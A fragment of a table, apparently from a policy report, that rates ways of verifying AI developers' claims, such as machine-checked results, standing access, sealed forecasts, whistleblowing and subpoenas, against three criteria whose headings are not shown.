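| Machine-checked results | Yes, for tasks a computer can mark | No | No |
| Proofs of inference | Only which model produced a result | No | No |
| Standing access | Yes | Yes, but evaluators must interpret the data | Partly, by examining the evidence behind it |
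| Scheduled indicators | Partly | Yes, if definitions stay fixed | Partly, through better estimates of *r* |
| Shared perplexity test | Partly, because it misses reinforcement learning | Partly | No |
| Sealed forecasts | No | No | Yes, once they come due |
| Current reporting laws | Partly, through risk assessments | No | No |
| Whistleblowing | Partly | Partly | Only whether staff privately believe it |
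| Subpoenas | Partly | Yes, if the company kept records | Yes, for old forecasts that have come due |
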